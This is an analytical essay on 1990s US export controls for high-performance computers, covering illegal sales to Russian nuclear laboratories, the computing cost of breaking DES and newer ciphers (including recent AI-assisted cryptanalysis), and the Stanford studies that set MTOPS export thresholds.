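The Energy Department's reasoning implied that Russia, which had carried out hundreds of tests, had less to gain from fast computers than China did. Russia's two main weapons laboratories, Chelyabinsk-70 and Arzamas-16, still wanted them. In the autumn of 1995 two American manufacturers, named in press reports as IBM and Convex, applied for licences to sell computers to the laboratories, giving pollution monitoring as the purpose. The following summer the Russian atomic energy ministry asked for a more powerful Convex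 machine and said openly that it would help maintain the nuclear stockpile.

GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (1996) rated that Convex at about 34,500 MTOPS. Less than seven months later, Johnson's GAO testimony, *Export Controls* (1997), gave a maximum of 22,275 MTOPS for the same model with the same number of processors. Both figures were far above anything in Russia. Johnson thought it unlikely that Russia's weapons laboratories had a computer faster than about 3,500 MTOPS, because no sales of faster ones were known. Officials at Lawrence Livermore had told GAO that the Russians could link smaller computers into a faster system, but the officials did not know whether anyone had done so.

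The Commerce Department turned down the applications in October 1996, but by then American machines were already reaching the laboratories without licences. Silicon Graphics had shipped its four computers to Chelyabinsk-70 in September for $650,000. Diamond (1997), in *U.S. Investigating Computer Exports To Russian Nuclear Weapons Labs*, reports that the buyer promised to use them to model water pollution from radioactive substances.

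The USIS Washington File's *IBM Unit Fined $8.5 Million for Computer Exports to Russia* (1998) reprints the Justice Department's account of a sale by IBM's Moscow subsidiary. In September 1996 the subsidiary sold 16 workstations, with switches to link them, to a Russian company called Ofort for about $1.5 million, knowing that they were going to the Arzamas-16 laboratory. The workstations travelled by truck from the Netherlands in early October, and one of the subsidiary's employees helped install them in November. Between those dates, the Commerce Department told IBM that it would not license a different computer for the same laboratory. A seventeenth machine left for Russia in February 1997. According to Miller (1998), in *IBM Unit Admits It Made Illegal Sales*, the subsidiary had told IBM headquarters that the computers were for oil field research.

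The atomic energy minister, Viktor Mikhailov, made the sales public at a press conference in January 1997. The IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty in July 1998 and paid the maximum criminal fine of $8.5 million. Silicon Graphics later pleaded guilty to two felony charges and agreed to a $1 million criminal fine, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control office.

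The IBM subsidiary admitted breaking a US rule that required a licence for any item, whatever its speed, if the seller knew or had reason to know that it would be used for work on nuclear explosives. The case therefore did not depend on a speed threshold. Arms Control Today's *U.S. HPCs to Be Moved to Russian Civilian Center* puts the IBM computers at 10,000 MTOPS, or about 600 for each of the 16 workstations, well under the military limit of 2,000.

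The United States objected to Russia using the computers even to maintain its existing weapons. A State Department spokesman, James Rubin, said in October 1997 that helping Russia keep its nuclear weapons reliable was contrary to US policy, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *Controversy Over Russia Supercomputer Purchase* (1997). Russian officials felt cheated, saying that American negotiators had hinted in 1995 that Russia could buy such computers if it joined the test ban, according to Physics Today's *IBM Sales to Russian Lab Lead to New Restrictions* (1998). Rubin denied that the United States had ever made that commitment. Refusing the computers also put the test ban at risk, because a laboratory that loses confidence in its warheads has a stronger reason to resume testing.

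It is much less clear what the machines did for Russian weapons. Johnson calculated that Chelyabinsk-70 could combine its new computers into a system of about 9,000 MTOPS, or 14,000 with other machines that Mikhailov had mentioned, while Diamond gives about 4,400 for the four Silicon Graphics machines together. These estimates are about 1.25 to 4 times the 3,500 MTOPS that GAO thought was the most Russia was likely to have in one computer. The gain was larger if the laboratories had been working with less than that.

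The Christian Science Monitor's *Of Supercomputers And National Security* stated that simulating a nuclear blast takes at least 10,000 MTOPS, which would make the IBM system just good enough. The Los Alamos figures do not support a single threshold. They indicate that a country with Russia's test data needs 400 to 10,000 MTOPS for advanced weapons, so Russia was probably already within that range and the new computers took it to the top. The IBM system was still about a hundred times too slow for full three-dimensional models.

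The Wisconsin Project's *Russia's Nuclear Labs Get U.S. Supercomputers* warned that the Silicon Graphics machines would enhance Russia's ability to design warheads. This prediction is plausible, since faster computers allow more runs, but the public accounts of the affair do not identify any warhead that Russia improved or kept in service because of the American computers.

Russia might also have matched these computers fairly soon by other means. In April 1998 Los Alamos built a computer called Avalon in four days from 70 mass-produced processors. It cost $150,000 and was rated at 37,905 MTOPS, nearly four times the rating of the IBM system, according to *High Performance Computers*. Linked machines of this kind often run at a small fraction of their rated speed, and industry and government experts who met in October 1997 thought that a hostile state would need several years to write software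 that made full use of one. But the IBM system was itself a set of linked workstations, so the Russians faced some of the same difficulty with it.

Russia declined to return the IBM machines. In September 1999, almost three years after the first truck left the Netherlands, the American and Russian governments announced that the 16 workstations had gone from the weapons laboratory to a civilian computing centre in the same town. Two months earlier, President Clinton had announced new limits under which civilian buyers in Russia could buy computers rated at up to 12,300 MTOPS, which was more than the whole IBM system's rating.

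## Cryptanalysis and the amount of computing needed to break a cipher

Code-breaking was the other traditional reason for controlling fast computers. A cipher scrambles a message with a secret key, and cryptanalysis is reading the message without that key. The computing that nuclear weapons need depends on test data and how much doubt a government will accept, but anyone can calculate the work needed for the simplest attack on a cipher from the length of its key. Goodman and colleagues nevertheless concluded in 1995 that code-breaking could no longer justify a control threshold.

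### Counting the keys

Brute-force search means trying every possible key until one turns the scrambled text into a readable message. A key is a string of ones and zeros, called bits. A key of *n* bits has 2^*n* possible values, so the search takes at most 2^*n* trials, and each added bit doubles the work. The attacker needs no test data or model of the physical world.

The Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977 for unclassified communications, was a cipher with a 56-bit key. There are 2^56 possible keys, or about 7.2 × 10^16. To try them all in 24 hours, an attacker has to test about 8.3 × 10^11 keys a second. On average, the right key turns up halfway through, so half that speed gives an average search time of one day. A 64-bit key would multiply both speeds by 256.

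Converting this speed into MTOPS requires the number of operations needed to test a key, which depends on the program and the hardware. If a test takes 200 operations, a full search in a day requires about 170 million MTOPS, roughly 160 times the speed that Intel's record-breaking machine for the American weapons laboratories reached in December 1996.

### Why the total gave no threshold

That figure does not have to be met by a single computer. An official who thought it did would have concluded that no machine in the world could break DES in a day, and that none needed controlling on that account. In a simulation of an explosion, each cell of the grid depends on its neighbours, so processors have to exchange results at every time step. Testing a key, however, does not depend on the result of testing any other. A code-breaker can sort the DES keys by their first ten bits into 1,024 equal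 blocks and give each block to a different computer. The computers need not communicate, except that the one that finds the key has to report it.

Ten computers of 150 MTOPS can therefore search about as fast as one of 1,500 MTOPS. A threshold between those two speeds blocks the purchase of the large machine but not of the ten small ones. To limit the search, a government would have to limit the total computing power in a country, including its office computers.

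Goodman and colleagues accepted that only high-performance computers could once be used for code-breaking. They judged that by 1995 networked workstations or simple parallel machines could provide significant capabilities to a country with limited means and goals, such as one trying to read messages in a single cipher system of one foreign country. They concluded that cryptology could no longer serve as the basis for export controls on computers or for setting a threshold.

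### The DES machine of 1998

Three years later the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a nonprofit that campaigns for privacy and free speech online, showed how cheap a key search could be. American officials had said that decrypting one DES message would take months on multimillion-dollar networks of computers. To refute them, EFF and its partners built a machine in less than a year for under $250,000, using an ordinary personal computer to control a large array of custom chips. According to Rambus' *DES Key Search*, more than 37,000 search units tested keys at once.

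In July 1998 the machine won a code-breaking contest by finding a DES key in 56 hours. Timings collected by the computer scientist Richard Clayton show that it tested an average of 88.8 billion keys a second and was lucky to find the key after covering only 24.8 per cent of the possibilities. At that speed, a full search takes 9.4 days and an average search takes 4.7 days. *The Current State of DES* (Dr. Dobb's Journal, 1998) gives an average of 4.5 days and adds that cryptographers had correctly predicted the falling cost of such a machine, in some cases as early as the late 1970s.

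Meeting the 24-hour target with certainty would have taken ten of these machines. Ten times the project's budget is $2.5 million, but Rambus says that most of the money went on research and design, a one-time expense, so copies would have cost much less. In his foreword to EFF's book about the machine, Diffie (1998) wrote that such a device could extract DES keys in days at reasonable prices, or in hours at high prices.

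A limit on the MTOPS rating of computers would have done little to stop anyone from building the Electronic Frontier Foundation's DES cracker. The machine's only general-purpose computer was a PC, and the EFF's book *Cracking DES* contained the complete design of the chips, boards and software. The EFF sold the book only on paper, because American export controls on encryption might have made it a crime to publish the same information on the internet.

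The custom chips show that a brute-force search can be cheap, but the Stanford authors had argued from ordinary computers. Volunteers who linked their machines over the internet provided a closer test of that argument. In early 1998 they took 38.89 days to find a DES key, after searching 88.4 per cent of the possibilities, according to Clayton. In January 1999 nearly 100,000 PCs working with the EFF machine found another in 22 hours and 15 minutes, according to EFF's *Cracking DES*. That met the 24-hour target, again with some luck, because the combined speed when the key was found, 245 billion keys a second, is enough to test only 29 per cent of the keys in a day.

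If the EFF machine contributed about 92 billion keys a second to that total, each PC tested about 1.5 million. Some 550,000 such PCs could have tested every DES key in a day. The House Select Committee counted about 4.5 million uncontrolled desktops, portables and other small computers in China for 1998, and Chinese companies made about 60 per cent of them.

Diffie pointed out in EFF's announcement that nobody can conceal a vast collaboration over the internet, so it is useless against real secret messages. A government could use computers in its own offices, but it would have to organise the work and keep it quiet. The custom machine avoids this problem because it can fit in one room.

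### What intelligence agencies need

The House Select Committee listed cryptography among the military purposes for which the American HPCs recently sold to China were useful. It reported that China encrypted its government networks, and it considered HPCs essential for encryption and for processing intelligence data. It noted that the National Security Agency (NSA), the American code-breaking agency, used some of the fastest computers available. The committee gave MTOPS figures for radar, weather forecasting and map-making but none for breaking codes. It accepted the Stanford point that widely available equipment could achieve significant results.

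The NSA's purchases are still evidence that fast computers help, since an agency that could do all its work on PCs would have little reason to buy anything else. Part of the explanation may be the number of keys it needs, because one DES search yields one key, and a target may use many keys and change them often. At the EFF machine's speed, finding one key a day on average takes about five machines, while finding a thousand a day takes about 4,700. Estimating the total computing needed therefore requires a judgment about how many keys an adversary wants.

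Much cryptanalysis also relies on methods other than brute force, and these may be harder to divide among separate computers. The Stanford study's discussion said that *some* cryptologic programs split up easily, but its summary judgement extended the claim to cryptologic applications in general without showing that this was true. The general conclusion is sound for brute-force search, but there is too little public evidence to support or refute it for other methods.

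Intelligence agencies keep their methods and workloads secret, so outsiders could not check how much computing the agencies needed. EFF described its device as the first *unclassified* hardware for cracking DES, so an agency may have built one earlier. John Gilmore, who led the EFF project, argued that private researchers have to establish the relevant facts independently when a government withholds them.

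The NSA's conduct is ambiguous. It had actively reviewed computer exports, but according to the House Select Committee it began to withdraw around 1993 and had left the debate entirely by 1995. The stated reason was that the American computer industry needed exports to stay healthy, which isn't evidence of what code-breakers could do with the machines. Still, the agency would probably have stayed if it had thought that foreign sales seriously endangered American codes.

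### How better methods change the requirement

Brute-force search gives only an upper limit on the computing needed to break a cipher. A mathematical flaw in the cipher can let an attacker skip most of the search and use a much slower computer. Researchers broke SIKE, a candidate for a new American encryption standard, in an hour on a laptop.

In 2026 AI models began to find such flaws. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method of proving that a message is authentic, designed to withstand future quantum computers. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) describes it as the work of an international team. HAWK had survived two years of expert review in a competition run by NIST, the American standards institute. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview then found a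 better attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. One researcher, who was not an expert in this kind of cryptography, gave the model occasional guidance.

For the smallest HAWK key, the attack cut the expected work from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. An attacker who relied on faster hardware alone would need computer speeds to double 26 times to gain as much. By comparison, the rise in the American export threshold between 1991 and 1994 was slightly less than three doublings. The $100,000 paid for the discovery, which nobody has to make twice. Anyone who reads the published paper can run the attack at the lower cost, and a limit on computer exports cannot restore the old one. (Better algorithms also reduce the computing needed to train an AI model.)

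The damage was limited because HAWK was not yet in use and its larger keys remain impractical to attack. Its designers could restore the original security by doubling the key size, but this would remove many of the scheme's advantages.

A much faster method of attack can also leave a cipher as safe in practice as before. For about the same price, the same model found an attack 200 to 800 times faster than earlier ones on a weakened version of AES, the cipher that replaced DES. A brute-force search would speed up by about as much if the key were eight to ten bits shorter. But the attack requires the victim to encrypt 2^105 messages chosen by the attacker, which is impossible in practice, and it does not affect the full cipher.

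A later Anthropic result was a quantum attack on the mathematics behind several of NIST's new standards. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) found that the attack has a theoretical advantage as systems grow in a certain way. At the sizes in the current standards, however, it needs vastly more computation than previously known attacks. Even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few for it to break the smallest versions. An estimate of the computation saved by a better method therefore has to state the key size.

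### Factoring records and undisclosed weaknesses

RSA, one of the most widely used encryption systems, depends on the difficulty of factoring a very large number, which means finding the two prime numbers that multiply to make it. A set of challenge numbers published in 1991 lets researchers measure how large a number they can factor. In 2020 a team factored the 250-digit RSA-250, using tens of thousands of computers over several months. In September 2026 Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, factored RSA-260. Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* quotes a member of the 2020 team who expected RSA-260 to take roughly three times as much computing as RSA-250.

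Cook calculates in *New RSA number factored* that an 862-bit RSA key is about as strong as a 74-bit key in a cipher like DES. A 74-bit key is 18 bits longer than a DES key, so finding it takes about 262,000 times as much work. The EFF machine would need more than 3,000 years, on average, to find one.

The record lasted 16 days. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026), published on 19 September, gives the factors of an 896-bit number, which Weis found with Claude. Anyone can check them by multiplication. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that Weis, a researcher at Anthropic, ran the job on idle GPUs, the processors that AI companies use to train and run their models. RSA keys in everyday use have about 2,000 bits or more. By the standard formula for the best published method, factoring a 2,048-bit number takes tens of billions of times as much work as factoring RSA-896,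 and Ivezic considered it still infeasible for conventional computers.

That comparison assumes that attackers have nothing better than the published method. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their statement did not name the affected systems. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed and advised people to assume that the problem affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves, another common system.

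The two companies said that the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's new standards. They planned to move their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that researchers expect the attacks to improve. Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding their methods, which gives defenders time to replace vulnerable systems but also prevents outsiders from calculating how much computing an attack on those systems would now take.

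## The 1995 survey of aircraft, submarine, sensor and weather computing

If simple atomic bombs and code-breaking could no longer justify a speed limit on computer exports, the case for a limit had to rest largely on other military work. Goodman and colleagues therefore spent much of their 1995 study for CISAC on computing for conventional weapons and for military operations such as missile tracking and weather forecasting. They tried to assign each task a computer speed in MTOPS.

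### How the team gathered its figures

The team reviewed about 700 Defense Department applications. Most of the records came from databases that the department's High-Performance Computing Modernization Office had compiled to support computer purchases. The databases listed the computers that projects were using and what the projects expected to need later, but not the minimum computing power each project needed.

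To find these minimum requirements, the researchers had to interview the people who did the work. They had about three months for the whole study, so they could cover only a small fraction of the applications this way. They chose applications that had mattered in earlier export decisions, made unusual demands on computers, or represented a broad category.

The answers were subjective, because the interviewees were used to asking for more computing power, not less. Each named a computer that would be just enough for the program, and the researchers looked up its rating. The study's minimums are therefore usually the speeds of real computers that someone had used or knew about, and the true minimums could be lower. Goodman and colleagues conceded that their figures reflected actual practice, not an analysis of the calculations.

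One of the study's charts gives "minimum" requirements for about 600 research and development applications, far more than the team had covered in interviews. Most of those figures are presumably the speeds of computers in use, not true minimums. Converting the figures into MTOPS added more error. For several systems, the team knew only the speed the computer had to sustain, and multiplied it by 1.6 to 2 to estimate the MTOPS rating. All the applications were American, which GAO later criticised.

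The interviews still produced something the databases lacked, a comparison between the computer people used and the least they thought would do:

| Work | Computer used or planned (MTOPS) | Least thought sufficient (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| F-117A stealth attack aircraft | 189 | 0.8 |
| Competing design for the B-2 stealth bomber | 189 | 189 |
| F-22 fighter | 958 | 189, probably |
| Joint strike aircraft | 4,864 | 3,485 |
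| Sonar modelling in shallow water | up to 21,125 | 8,000–9,600 |
| Shipboard defence against cruise missiles | about 13,000 | about 7,400 |

### Stealth aircraft

The F-117A, which Lockheed designed between 1978 and 1980, has the widest gap in the table between the computer used and the minimum needed. According to the study, Lockheed used an IBM 3090 mainframe rated at 189 MTOPS. Senior computational scientists at the company estimated that a VAX-11/780 minicomputer, rated at 0.8 MTOPS, less than 1/200 of the mainframe's speed, would have just met their needs.

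The higher figure must be wrong, because IBM announced the 3090 in February 1985 (IBM 1987), about five years after the design work. Lockheed may have used an older mainframe, which would probably have been slower, or the interviewees may have been remembering a later project. The VAX estimate fits the dates, since that machine came out in 1977.

The study calls it a myth that Lockheed gave the F-117A a surface of flat panels because its computers were too weak to handle curves, and attributes the shape to the frequencies of the radars that the aircraft had to evade. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the Skunk Works Fielded Stealth* reports instead that the design was faceted because Lockheed's early computer modelling could calculate in only two dimensions. Smithsonian Magazine's *Unconventional Weapon* adds that the engineer Denys Overholser believed the wings could have curves but could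 not prove it.

Theory and software may have been as much of an obstacle as hardware. Lockheed Martin's *Denys Overholser* traces the company's radar software, ECHO 1, to a translated Soviet physics paper that Overholser found in the mid-1970s. The 0.8 MTOPS estimate is therefore the minimum for a team that already had ECHO 1 and was designing an aircraft made of flat panels. A country with a Cray but no such software would first have had to work out the method.

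The B-2 has a smoother shape. Its designers had to evade radars in a different frequency range, which allowed curves but made the calculations harder. One team in the competition for the bomber used the same 189 MTOPS mainframe, which the study gives as the smallest computer that could have done the job effectively. The date is a problem here too, because the Air Force chose Northrop's design in 1981.

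For the F-22, the study estimates that the 189 MTOPS mainframe would probably have been enough, but contradicts this in the next paragraph. There it says that nobody could design an aircraft of this type without high-performance computers, because lesser machines could not process the detailed three-dimensional simulations at all. If the second statement is right, the minimum lies between 189 MTOPS and the 958 MTOPS of the Cray that the designers used.

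Faster airflow simulation may also have contributed less to the aircraft than the purchase of a Cray suggests. Raj (2020), in *Evolution of ACA*, recalls a February 1991 conversation about the YF-22, the F-22 prototype. Someone asked how many more design cycles the team could complete with more advanced airflow simulation, and the answer was zero. This is one engineer's recollection, and it concerns only airflow, not radar calculations.

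The newest aircraft in the survey was a candidate for the Joint Advanced Strike Technology programme, which later led to the F-35. Its designers were using an Intel computer rated at 4,864 MTOPS. They believed the minimum was 3,485 MTOPS, the rating of the Intel machine they had used before. They knew from working on that machine that it was enough, but they had no similar experience with anything slower.

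### Submarines, sonar and armour

Submarine designers seemed less able to reduce their computing needs. One project simulated how sound travels through a submarine's structure and into the water, using a Cray C916 rated at 21,125 MTOPS. Each run took 10 to 20 hours, and the project needed at least 2,000 runs. Running 2,000 would take 20,000 to 40,000 hours, or about 2.3 to 4.6 years of continuous computing.

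Goodman and colleagues saw little chance that another country could use uncontrolled computers to repeat this work. They put the lower bound, the speed of the best computers whose spread nobody could prevent, at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in mid-1995. Going by rated speed, one 5,000 MTOPS computer would need 10 to 19 years. The program did not divide well among processors, so linking several machines would not shorten a single run much.

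But a laboratory could give whole runs to different machines, as code-breakers do with blocks of keys. Ten such computers could finish all 2,000 runs in one to two years, provided that each had enough memory for a run and designers did not need the result of one run to set up the next. The study does not discuss this possibility.

A related project had a strict memory requirement. Submarines were operating more often in shallow water, and designers wanted to reduce the noise from turbulent flow around them. A typical simulation needed at least 128 million 64-bit words of memory, or about a gigabyte, and the largest Cray configuration in use had four times that. According to the study, only a 16-processor Cray could run the program adequately. The MTOPS rating does not count memory, so two computers could have the same rating even if only one could run the simulation.

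According to the study, sonar designers need an absolute minimum of 8,000 to 9,600 MTOPS to model how the shape of the sea floor affects sound in shallow water. Its summary, however, says that acoustic sensor development and the associated modelling need at least 20,000 MTOPS. The summary gives the same minimum for work on target recognition templates, the stored patterns that help a radar identify an aircraft. It adds that this work cannot readily move to clusters of ordinary computers, but the project description says it could move to very large clusters of powerful workstations. The project descriptions deserve more weight than the summary because they concern particular programs and give reasons.

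Developing a sensor can take far more computing than using it. Navy researchers working on ways to detect submarines without sound used a computer of about 2,000 to 4,600 MTOPS, which finished a typical task overnight. A workstation cluster would have taken up to two weeks and given less accurate results, which was unacceptable by American standards, according to the study. The finished sensor was expected to need only about 500 MTOPS, so a country that stole or bought the design would not need the larger computer.

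Researchers who designed tank armour accepted much longer waits. On a Cray-2 rated at 1,098 MTOPS, a full analysis of one candidate armour took up to 14,000 hours, or about 19 months. The C916 has about 19 times the rating and might do the same work in a month.

### Weather forecasting

Military forecasters use the same basic methods as civilian ones, but they need detailed forecasts for small areas anywhere in the world at short notice. Goodman and colleagues reported that a global model with a grid spacing of 120 km could run on a workstation of about 200 MTOPS. A typical tactical model with 45 km spacing needed more than 10,000 MTOPS, about 50 times as much, although its grid was less than three times as fine.

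The rule that making a three-dimensional grid *r* times finer multiplies the work by *r*^4 roughly accounts for the gap. Here *r* is 120/45, or about 2.67, which gives

(120/45)^4 ≈ 51.

Multiplying 200 MTOPS by 51 gives about 10,200, close to the study's figure. In Route Fifty's *NWS preps for storm of data* (2000), an American weather official said the volume of data grew 16-fold with each doubling of resolution, the same factor the fourth-power rule gives for computing work. His service planned to go from 32 km to 10 km resolution within five years, which would multiply the computing work by about 105 under that rule.

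The close match for the military models is partly luck. Forecasters can use a finer horizontal grid without adding vertical layers in proportion. Without extra layers, the scaling factor is (120/45)^3, or about 19, and the estimate falls to 3,800 MTOPS. The coarse model was also global, while tactical models concentrate on smaller regions.

The requirement of 10,000 MTOPS appears to be roughly the rating of the computer that the forecasters already had, rather than an independent estimate of the minimum. All the American armed services ran their forecasts on eight-processor Crays rated at 10,625 MTOPS, which the study describes as barely adequate.

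The Air Force could produce special forecasts at 5 km spacing on the same Crays by covering a shorter period. Going from 45 km to 5 km over the same area and period would take 9^4, or 6,561, times as much work. A requirement of 10,000 MTOPS for weather forecasting is therefore incomplete without the area, length and level of detail of the forecast.

Weather forecasters have no obvious limit to how much computing power they can use. Kalnay (2016) calls resolution one of the most important factors in a forecast's accuracy. In 2016 NOAA, the civilian agency that includes the US weather service, had two forecasting computers of 2.89 petaflops each. Each had about 270,000 times the speed rating of the military's 1995 Cray, but by the fourth-power rule this allows a grid only about 23 times finer. Kalnay argued for another thousandfold increase in computing power, which would allow a grid another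 5.6 times finer.

Weather models were harder to run on linked computers than key searches were, because the processors have to keep exchanging results, as they do in a simulated explosion. In one experiment, researchers linked 16 IBM workstations of about 40 MTOPS each, for a nominal total of 640 MTOPS. The cluster ran a forecasting model at a quarter of the speed of a single Cray processor rated at 500 MTOPS, and using more than eight workstations added little speed. The researchers expected the cluster to reach only half the Cray's performance even with connections 100 times faster. For this kind of work, an export limit on large machines could be a real obstacle even to a country with plenty of small ones.

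### Computers on ships and aircraft

In the mid-1990s the American military was developing infrared sensors to protect ships from missiles such as the Russian Sunburn, which manoeuvres at high speed just above the water. Existing sensors could not reliably detect or track it. Engineers wrote the software on an 8,980 MTOPS computer and expected the shipboard system to need about 13,000 MTOPS, although about 7,400 might be just enough. The calculation divides well among processors, but a ship has limited space and power for a cluster.

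An aircraft can need more computing power to fly and fight than its designers needed to develop it. The F-22 was to carry a pair of computers rated at about 9,000 MTOPS, more than nine times the rating of the Cray that engineers had used to design it.

Other projects had requirements that no portable computer could yet meet. One unmanned aircraft was to produce radar images of a strip 50 km wide as it flew, which would take about 80,000 MTOPS. A new sonar system, towed in several lines behind a vessel, would need at least 120,000 MTOPS. These figures are for systems the American military hoped to build, and a less ambitious system might still be dangerous.

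AWACS, the American radar aircraft that monitors air combat, shows how much a force can do with slower computers. It was in service for years with a radar processor that ran at 600 million operations a second. A recent upgrade had made the processor twenty times faster, at about 12 billion operations a second, which improved the chance of detecting targets and reduced false alarms.

### The totals

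According to Goodman and colleagues, more than two-thirds of the development applications could run on computers whose spread nobody could prevent. About five per cent of the rest needed 7,000 to 8,000 MTOPS, and a smaller number needed at least 10,000. These figures leave roughly a fifth of the applications unaccounted for, even if the five per cent refers to all of them. They also report that very few applications lay between 4,000 and 7,000 MTOPS, so it is hard to tell where the missing ones belong.

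By contrast, nearly all the operational military applications that the team examined needed 7,000 MTOPS or more, and most needed more than 10,000. This finding and the earlier one both informed the 1996 export thresholds.

The first total draws on hundreds of database records, while the second depends on a much smaller set of projects, some of which the team chose because their computing demands were unusual. The high total fits the systems under development much better than those already in service, many of which needed far less than 7,000 MTOPS according to the study's descriptions. Battle management systems then in use ran on computers of 100 to 1,000 MTOPS. An Air Force system for warning of missile launches combined three servers of 1,700 MTOPS each with 14 workstations of 300 MTOPS each.

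The total for development work is less precise than it looks, but the main conclusion drawn from it is credible. The figures probably overstate the computing power needed, because most came from computers in use and the interviewees were accustomed to asking for more. If so, more than two-thirds of the projects could run on uncontrolled computers.

### What else the programmes needed

Computing was seldom the only obstacle for a country that wanted these weapons, and often not the main one. Goodman and colleagues thought advanced composite materials were a greater problem than computers for anyone trying to build a stealth aircraft. For quiet submarines, they listed advanced materials and computer-controlled machine tools as obstacles.

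Manufacturing experience also matters. After the United States lost an F-117 in the Balkans, General John Jumper, the head of Air Combat Command, said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Two Decades of Stealth* that it would be "very, very hard" for an adversary to copy the aircraft from the wreckage. He pointed to America's many years of experience with stealth. A slow computer may be enough for a country that has the materials and skills.

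Better software can take the place of faster hardware. When American forces deployed to the Persian Gulf in 1990, their communications network ran mostly on workstations of about 21 and 53 MTOPS and could not keep up. By the ground attack in February 1991, software improvements had made it work efficiently without any hardware upgrades.

Most development programmes could also use slower computers if they had more time and could afford to leave staff idle. For others, a slower machine meant poorer results. One flight-test project could analyse trajectories on six linked minicomputers totalling about 6 MTOPS, but the results were very limited. It was moving to a Cray of 3,439 MTOPS so that it could process many more sensor readings as they arrived.

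When an official says that a weapon "requires" a certain computing speed, the official may therefore mean only that American engineers would find anything slower wasteful. That is a weak reason to expect an export ban to stop another country, which may have cheaper labour, a later deadline or lower standards. "Requires" is more accurate when a program will not fit in a smaller computer's memory, or when a ship has seconds to react to a missile, because waiting longer for a smaller or slower machine would not produce a usable answer.

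For computers on board ships and aircraft, size and power consumption can matter as much as speed. Honeywell was developing an airborne version of Intel's Paragon computer that fit about 8,000 MTOPS into a cubic foot, for aircraft with only a few kilowatts of spare power. A room full of linked workstations could reach the same total rating but could not operate on an aircraft, and its cables and connections would be vulnerable to vibration. An export limit in MTOPS applies equally to a compact computer built for an aircraft and a large one of the same speed that can only work in an office.

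## How the Stanford studies turned application needs into export thresholds

An export limit should depend on what computers foreign buyers can already get, as well as on how much computing each military task needs. A limit of 10,000 MTOPS lets a foreign laboratory buy everything it needs for work that takes 8,000, while a limit of 2,000 keeps officials busy with licences for machines that the same laboratory could get through a dealer. In their 1995 study for CISAC, Goodman and colleagues developed a method for setting a limit that avoids both mistakes. The government drew on it for the rules of January 1996, and two of the authors repeated the exercise in 1998.

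### The method

The method has four steps:

1. Find the lower bound, the speed of the best computers whose spread nobody can prevent.
2. List the minimum requirements of important military applications, and set aside those below the lower bound, because other countries can already get the computers for them.
3. Look for clusters, meaning speeds at which several of the remaining requirements lie close together.
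4. Place the threshold just below a cluster.

The smallest requirement left after step 2 is the upper bound. If *L* is the lower bound and *m*₁, *m*₂ and so on are the minimum requirements, the upper bound is

*U* = the smallest *m*ᵢ that is greater than *L*.

Any threshold between *L* and *U* protects the same applications. Suppose *L* is 4,500 MTOPS and the list has three entries from the 1995 survey: the joint strike aircraft at 3,485, shipboard missile defence at 7,400 and shallow-water sonar modelling at 8,000. Export controls cannot protect the aircraft application because its requirement is below *L*. Limits of 4,600 and 7,300 both protect the other two, but the lower limit also requires a licence for every computer between those speeds, with no gain in security.

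This reasoning depends on how complete and accurate the list is. If the researchers missed an important application that needs 6,000 MTOPS, a limit of 7,300 would allow the export of computers that can run it. The requirements are also uncertain because the team's conversion of sustained speeds into MTOPS was rough. A requirement of 7,400 at its highest conversion rate becomes about 5,900 at its lowest.

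### Finding the lower bound

The lower bound is the speed of the best Western computer that governments cannot keep track of or the best computer available in the countries they worry about, whichever is faster. In 1995 the Western computers set the lower bound. India had introduced a computer of about 1,500 megaflops in 1992, and China's Galaxy-II, tested the same year, reached 400 megaflops, but American workstations with several processors had since overtaken both.

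These workstations were hard to control because customers could upgrade them. Silicon Graphics' Challenge series took up to 36 processors, and Cray's CS6400 took up to 64. In March 1994 a Silicon Graphics machine with two processors cost $128,000, and the same model with 18 cost $1.2 million. A buyer could start with a small model and plug in more boards without the manufacturer's help, so the manufacturer might know where each machine was but not how many processors it had.

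Goodman and colleagues listed other things that make a computer hard to track: small size, age, a low entry price, sales through dealers and a large number of machines in use. They admitted that controllability is a matter of degree. Companies' estimates of how many machines are too many to track ranged from about 200 to several thousand.

To get a figure for each year, the authors assumed that a model becomes uncontrollable about two years after it first ships, by which time many units are in use and a second-hand market has formed. This gave lower bounds of about 4,200 MTOPS for 1995, 4,800 for 1996 and 7,600 for 1997. Their summary gives looser figures of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in mid-1995, about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997, and more than 16,000 before the end of the decade.

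The two-year delay is a judgement, and the authors conceded that it might be too long, because manufacturers often make 70 to 90 per cent of a workstation's lifetime sales in the first two years. With a one-year delay, the figure of 7,600 MTOPS would apply to 1996 instead of 1997. Yet the authors wrote that even with the shorter delay, a threshold of 7,000 MTOPS would probably last until the end of 1996 or early 1997, which is hard to reconcile with their own numbers.

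The studies also left clusters of linked workstations out of the calculation, although governments could not control those either. The lower bound is therefore about right for weather models, which run poorly on clusters, but too low for key searches.

### Three ways of choosing

Officials who know both bounds still have to pick a figure. The simplest policy is to restrict every computer that governments can, which puts the threshold at the lower bound. This requires no knowledge of applications, so mistakes in the survey don't affect it. But exporters then need licences even for machines that would not let a foreign military do anything new.

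A government can instead protect specific applications by setting the threshold just below the upper bound. This allows sales of computers that fall between the two bounds, but only a good survey can show that those sales are harmless. When the bounds are close together, both policies produce nearly the same threshold.

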